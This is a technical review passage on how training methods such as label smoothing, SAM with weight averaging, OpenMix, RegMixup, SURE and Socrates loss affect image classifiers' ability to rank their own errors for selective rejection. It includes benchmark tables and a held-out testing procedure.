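Suppose a classifier has a 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50 chance of being correct on four equally common inputs, and it answers only two of them. Answering the two it is most likely to get right gives an average accuracy of 0.925. If it instead answers the inputs with chances of 0.95 and 0.70, its accuracy is 0.825, and the difference of 0.10 is the ranking error.

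This is one of five terms in their bound on how far a classifier falls short of a perfect ranking. The others cover noise in the labels, the limits of the model, sampling error, and a remainder for imperfect training and changes in the data. A new confidence score doesn't change any predictions, so it can help only by changing which inputs the system accepts.

Replacing the old score with a strictly increasing function of it can't improve how a classifier ranks its errors, because the inputs stay in the same order. Histogram binning, a calibration method that gives every input in a bin the same score, can make the ranking worse, because the choice among tied inputs is then arbitrary.

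Temperature scaling can reorder inputs when there are three or more classes, and the new order can persist as the temperature rises. In Rabanser and Papernot's own example, one input has logits of −2, −3 and −3 and the other has 0, −0.1 and −3. Their order reverses at a temperature of about 1.7 and stays reversed at every higher one. Rabanser and Papernot expect reordering to matter little because two inputs change places only at isolated temperatures, but since reversals can persist, the number of pairs reversed at a given temperature has to be measured. On CIFAR-100, they found that temperature scaling left the excess AURC largely unchanged. On ImageNet, however, a tuned temperature more than halved the NAURC of EfficientNet-V2-XL.

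In the CIFAR-100 experiments, deep ensembles improved the ranking most. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, five in this case. Averaging can change the ranking because the networks may agree on an easy image and disagree on a hard one. However, five networks take about five times as much computation to train and run as one.

### Lost or misordered

A smoothed network with a poor MSP ranking may have lost the information about which predictions are doubtful, or its logits may still contain that information in a form that the MSP uses badly. One way to find out is to rank the smoothed network's predictions with a better confidence score and compare it with an ordinary network. If the smoothed network still ranks its errors worse, it has probably lost some of that information. If the two rank equally well, the poor ranking came mostly from the MSP.

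The evidence favours the explanation that label smoothing misorders predictions, because normalization brought Xia and colleagues' smoothed networks close to their cross-entropy baselines. There could still be a small loss that isn't visible in their curves, and the curves don't establish that the normalized networks outperform cross-entropy at low risk.

The repaired network keeps its extra accuracy, but this helps little with rejection. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, label smoothing raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.4% to 76.9%. If both networks had an NAURC of 0.2, a typical value for public models after normalization, the extra half point would lower the AURC by about 3%, from 0.0715 to 0.0694. The benefit could be even smaller under a strict risk limit, because many of the additional correct answers are probably on hard images that the system would reject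 anyway.

No comparable test settles the question for mixup or focal loss. The nearest evidence concerns unfamiliar images, where Xiong and colleagues recovered about two thirds of the lost AUROC by retraining the last layer. Any information the features had lost may not matter for ranking errors on familiar images.

Wang, Feng and Zhang argued in 2021 that regularization can do damage that later calibration doesn't undo. In Zhu and colleagues' summary of the finding, temperature scaling has more difficulty calibrating a network trained with regularization. Wang, Feng and Zhang proposed an inverse focal loss, which gives easy examples more weight where focal loss gives them less, and left the overconfidence to be corrected after training. Their concern about lost information is relevant here, but normalization works on smoothed networks, which shows that the information isn't necessarily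 lost when temperature scaling fails.

### Training towards flat minima

Zhu and colleagues also proposed a change to training in the 2022 paper that documented the harm. Late in training, their ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 became more accurate while its AUROC fell, which they call "reliable overfitting". Stopping early would preserve the ranking but give up accuracy, so they looked for a way to train to the end without the decline.

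One way to train the model differently is to search for flat minima, weight settings where small changes barely increase the loss. To turn a correct prediction into an error, a change in the weights must lower the probability of the true class and raise that of another. This is harder when the gap between the two probabilities, the margin, is large. A network whose correct predictions survive small changes should therefore give them large margins, while its errors may stay near the boundary between classes.

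They combined two existing methods. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the weights from many points late in training. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for weights whose worst near neighbour also has a low loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho} L(\theta + \delta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\delta$ for a small change to them and $\rho$ for the largest change allowed. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Each step needs two gradient computations, so training takes about twice as long.

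The table compares ordinary training with the combination, using the MSP as the confidence score. All values are percentages.

| Dataset | Network | Baseline AUROC | Flat-minima AUROC | Baseline ECE | Flat-minima ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet110 | 90.8 | 93.8 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 93.2 | 95.4 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 92.9 | 94.9 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvMixer | 92.0 | 94.8 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
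| CIFAR-100 | ResNet110 | 85.0 | 87.2 | 15.7 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 87.8 | 89.5 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 86.5 | 87.8 | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | ConvMixer | 86.3 | 88.0 | 7.4 | 6.4 |

Ranking and calibration improved in all eight pairings. The AURC of ResNet110 on CIFAR-100 fell by about a quarter, from 0.094 to 0.070. The AUROC of the four networks also rose by 2.9 to 5.3 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

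SAM and SWA improve on a sound cross-entropy baseline, which normalization did not do for the smoothed networks of Xia and colleagues. These gains also show that regularization need not harm the ranking. Unlike label smoothing, SAM and SWA act on the weights and do not change the labels.

In *SURE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with other networks, including a pretrained vision transformer. The combination had a higher AUROC than the baseline in all 14 of their pairings. The gain was 1.4 to 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 to 1.9 on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the gain ranged from almost zero to 1.8 points. Accuracy rose as well.

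The improvement is better established than its cause. Averaging weights from many points in training is somewhat like averaging the predictions of several networks, and flatness isn't needed to explain why such ensembles rank errors well, so the gain may come from the averaging itself. But SAM alone, which involves no averaging, raised the AUROC of ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 to 93.7, almost as much as the combination did.

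### OpenMix

Zhu and colleagues designed OpenMix, a version of mixup, to improve the ranking of errors. It blends training images with unrelated pictures (outliers) and gives the outliers an extra class. A blend of 70% cat and 30% outlier gets the label 0.7 cat, 0.3 "none of these". The network trains on these blends alongside the ordinary images, which keep their one-hot labels. At test time it can predict only the known classes, and the largest of their probabilities is the confidence score.

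Ordinary mixup assigns the softened part of a label to another real class, such as dog, whereas OpenMix assigns it to a class the network can never predict. The network can therefore learn to give strange mixtures low confidence without learning to give a clear cat picture some probability of being a dog.

The extra label and the blending are both necessary. When Zhu and colleagues gave unblended outliers the extra label, the AUROC of ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 rose from 90.1 to 91.2, but the AURC didn't improve and accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by almost two points. Unrelated photographs may be too easy to tell from the training images for the network to learn much from them about its likely mistakes. Blending moves them closer to the known classes, and the benefit first grows and then shrinks as they get closer. Even random noise helped when used as outliers, though real pictures worked better.

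The table gives the AUROC for the baseline, ordinary mixup, OpenMix and RegMixup, another variant of mixup. Each value is the average of three runs.

| Dataset | Network | Baseline | Mixup | RegMixup | OpenMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet110 | 90.1 | 86.2 | 89.4 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 93.1 | 90.8 | 92.3 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 93.1 | 89.9 | 92.0 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet110 | 84.9 | 84.6 | 84.8 | 85.8 |
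| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 86.2 | 86.1 | 87.1 | 87.5 |

OpenMix also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.5 points. On the most severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it raised ResNet110's average AUROC from 73.3 to 80.4.

OpenMix's main drawback is that it needs outliers. The CIFAR experiments used 300,000 images from which the known classes had been removed, and such a collection may be hard to assemble in a specialized field. Flat-minima training needs no extra data and had a lower AURC than OpenMix on CIFAR-10 for all three networks, though only marginally for WideResNet. Adding OpenMix to flat-minima training lowered the AURC further, from 0.0053 to 0.0039 for ResNet110 and from 0.0023 to 0.0017 for WideResNet.

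### RegMixup and the SURE recipe

RegMixup needs no outliers. It keeps the ordinary loss on whole images with one-hot labels and adds a second loss on blends of two training images:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(x, y) + L_{\text{CE}}(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y})$$

It uses $\alpha = 10$, which makes most blends close to half and half. About two thirds of the mixing weights lie between 0.39 and 0.61. Nearly all the soft labels therefore belong to visibly blended images, unlike in ordinary mixup with $\alpha = 0.2$. The network still trains on unblended images like those it will classify later.

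This removes most of mixup's harm. RegMixup had a higher AUROC than mixup in all six pairings in the table, but a lower one than the baseline in five. Its AURC was better than the baseline's in all six, partly because accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2.9 points. Judged by NAURC, calculated from the published accuracies and AURC values, RegMixup ranked errors better than the baseline in four pairings and worse in two, WideResNet and DenseNet on CIFAR-10.

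Li and colleagues found similarly mixed results, with RegMixup raising the AUROC in 8 of 14 pairings and lowering it in 6. Mixing images therefore doesn't always harm the ranking, but it can do so even when the blended images are added to ordinary training instead of replacing it.

SURE combines RegMixup with SAM, SWA and two further changes. One is the correctness ranking loss, which compares training images and penalizes the network for being more confident about the one it has classified correctly less often so far. The other replaces the last layer with one that compares the directions of the features and the class weights, ignoring their sizes.

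They tested many combinations with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The last column of the table shows the NAURC calculated from their accuracy and AURC, so that the gain in accuracy doesn't count as better ranking.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC × 1,000 | NAURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.9% | 87.0 | 69.4 | 0.180 |
| RegMixup | 77.0% | 87.7 | 63.1 | 0.170 |
| SAM and SWA | 77.8% | 88.6 | 55.0 | 0.145 |
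| RegMixup and ranking loss | 78.4% | 89.0 | 52.9 | 0.145 |
| RegMixup, SAM and SWA | 79.0% | 88.9 | 50.1 | 0.142 |
| SURE (all five) | 80.5% | 88.7 | 45.8 | 0.145 |

The full recipe has the best AURC, but it ranks errors no better than SAM and SWA alone. The additional ingredients improve only accuracy here. That is still useful because a more accurate system has fewer errors to reject, but it wouldn't justify the extra complexity for someone whose only problem is a bad ranking.

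Results for the pretrained transformer suggest that the recipe should not be applied everywhere. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 95.8 with ordinary training, 97.2 with flat-minima training (SAM and SWA), 94.3 with RegMixup and 94.4 with SURE. Accuracy was above 98%, so these figures rest on fewer than 200 errors per run. Even so, the drops of more than a point with RegMixup and SURE matter, because many people now build classifiers by fine-tuning a pretrained model. The published tables also repeat a few rows exactly for different settings, which must be misprints, so small differences in them deserve some caution.

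*From Misclassifications to Outliers* describes SURE+, a revised recipe from 2026 that drops the ranking loss and the special last layer. SURE+ keeps RegMixup, adds a second loss on images blended by another method, and uses newer versions of SAM and weight averaging.

### A 2026 loss with an "unknown" class

*Socrates Loss* (Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues, 2026) also adds an extra class, but uses no outliers. The network learns to give probability to an "unknown" class when its prediction for an ordinary training image is uncertain. A penalty applies whenever a wrong class has a higher probability than "unknown", and it grows with the difference. If the network gives a picture of a cat 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for "unknown", the penalty's weight is 0.2. The loss also has a factor like the one in focal loss, and a target that gradually mixes the label with the network's earlier predictions.

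Training a VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 with Socrates loss gave an ECE of 3.5% and an accuracy of 71.3%, compared with 7.5% and 71.9% for focal loss. With a ResNet-110, Socrates loss gave an ECE of 2.9% and an accuracy of 77.4%, compared with 6.5% and 76.6% for focal loss. It did less well in a fine-tuned transformer, where the ECE was 5.3% and the probabilities were too low.

Two of the methods that Socrates loss outperforms on ECE, self-adaptive training and a contrastive method called CCL-SC, were designed for selective classification. On the ResNet-110 their ECEs were 8.6% and 10.4%. The comparison covers only accuracy and calibration, so it doesn't show whether Socrates loss is better for rejection. It may be, since Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues observed that the "unknown" class gets more probability when the network is wrong. A simple next experiment would be to compute the AUROC with that probability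 as the rejection score.

### A test on held-out data

Practitioners can find out whether their own model has a ranking problem, and what would fix it, by testing on labelled data that the network hasn't trained on and that resembles the data it will receive in use. The published averages aren't enough to determine either for an individual model.

1. Divide the held-out data into a tuning half and a test half.
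2. On the tuning half, choose the norm order for logit normalization and a threshold for each score under consideration: the MSP, the gap between the two largest logits, and the normalized score.
3. On the test half, compare the AUROC and NAURC of the scores, and their coverage and selective risk at the chosen thresholds. Repeat the comparison on random resamples of the test half to see whether the differences are larger than chance.
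4. On the tuning half, train a small model to predict from the network's features and logits whether each prediction is right. Then compute the AUROC of its output on the test half.
5. If possible, train a cross-entropy baseline with the same recipe and put it through the same steps.

Step 4 is to look for ranking information that the simple scores miss. The true ranking error can't be measured because $a(x)$ is unknown, but if a separate model predicts the network's mistakes better than the network's own confidence does, the confidence must be missing some of that information. Rabanser and Papernot measure the separate model's advantage as the reduction in squared error when predicting mistakes, and derive an upper limit on the ranking error from the largest advantage any such model can achieve.

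The guarantee is weaker than stated because the proof omits a factor of $1/c$, where $c$ is the coverage. At 5% coverage, the limit should be 20 times as high. The measure of advantage also rewards a model that corrects overconfidence without changing the order, which is why step 4 uses AUROC. A small model that finds nothing may have had too few errors to learn from. This is another reason the data must be held out, since a network that has memorized its training set makes almost no errors on it.

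The amount of data limits how precisely coverage can be set and how low a risk the test can confirm. With 1,000 tuning images, a threshold meant to give 50% coverage will typically miss that target by about 1.6 percentage points. To be 95% confident that the selective risk is below 1%, one needs about 300 accepted test images with no errors, and more if there are any errors. At 10% coverage, the test half therefore needs at least 3,000 images.

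If the normalized score or the logit gap matches the baseline, that score can be used without retraining the network. If neither does but the small model in step 4 matches the baseline, the features still contain the information needed to rank errors, and the small model can serve as the confidence score. If nothing computed from the regularized network matches the baseline, retraining is the better choice. SAM with weight averaging is the first method to try because it needs no extra data and has improved both ranking and calibration.
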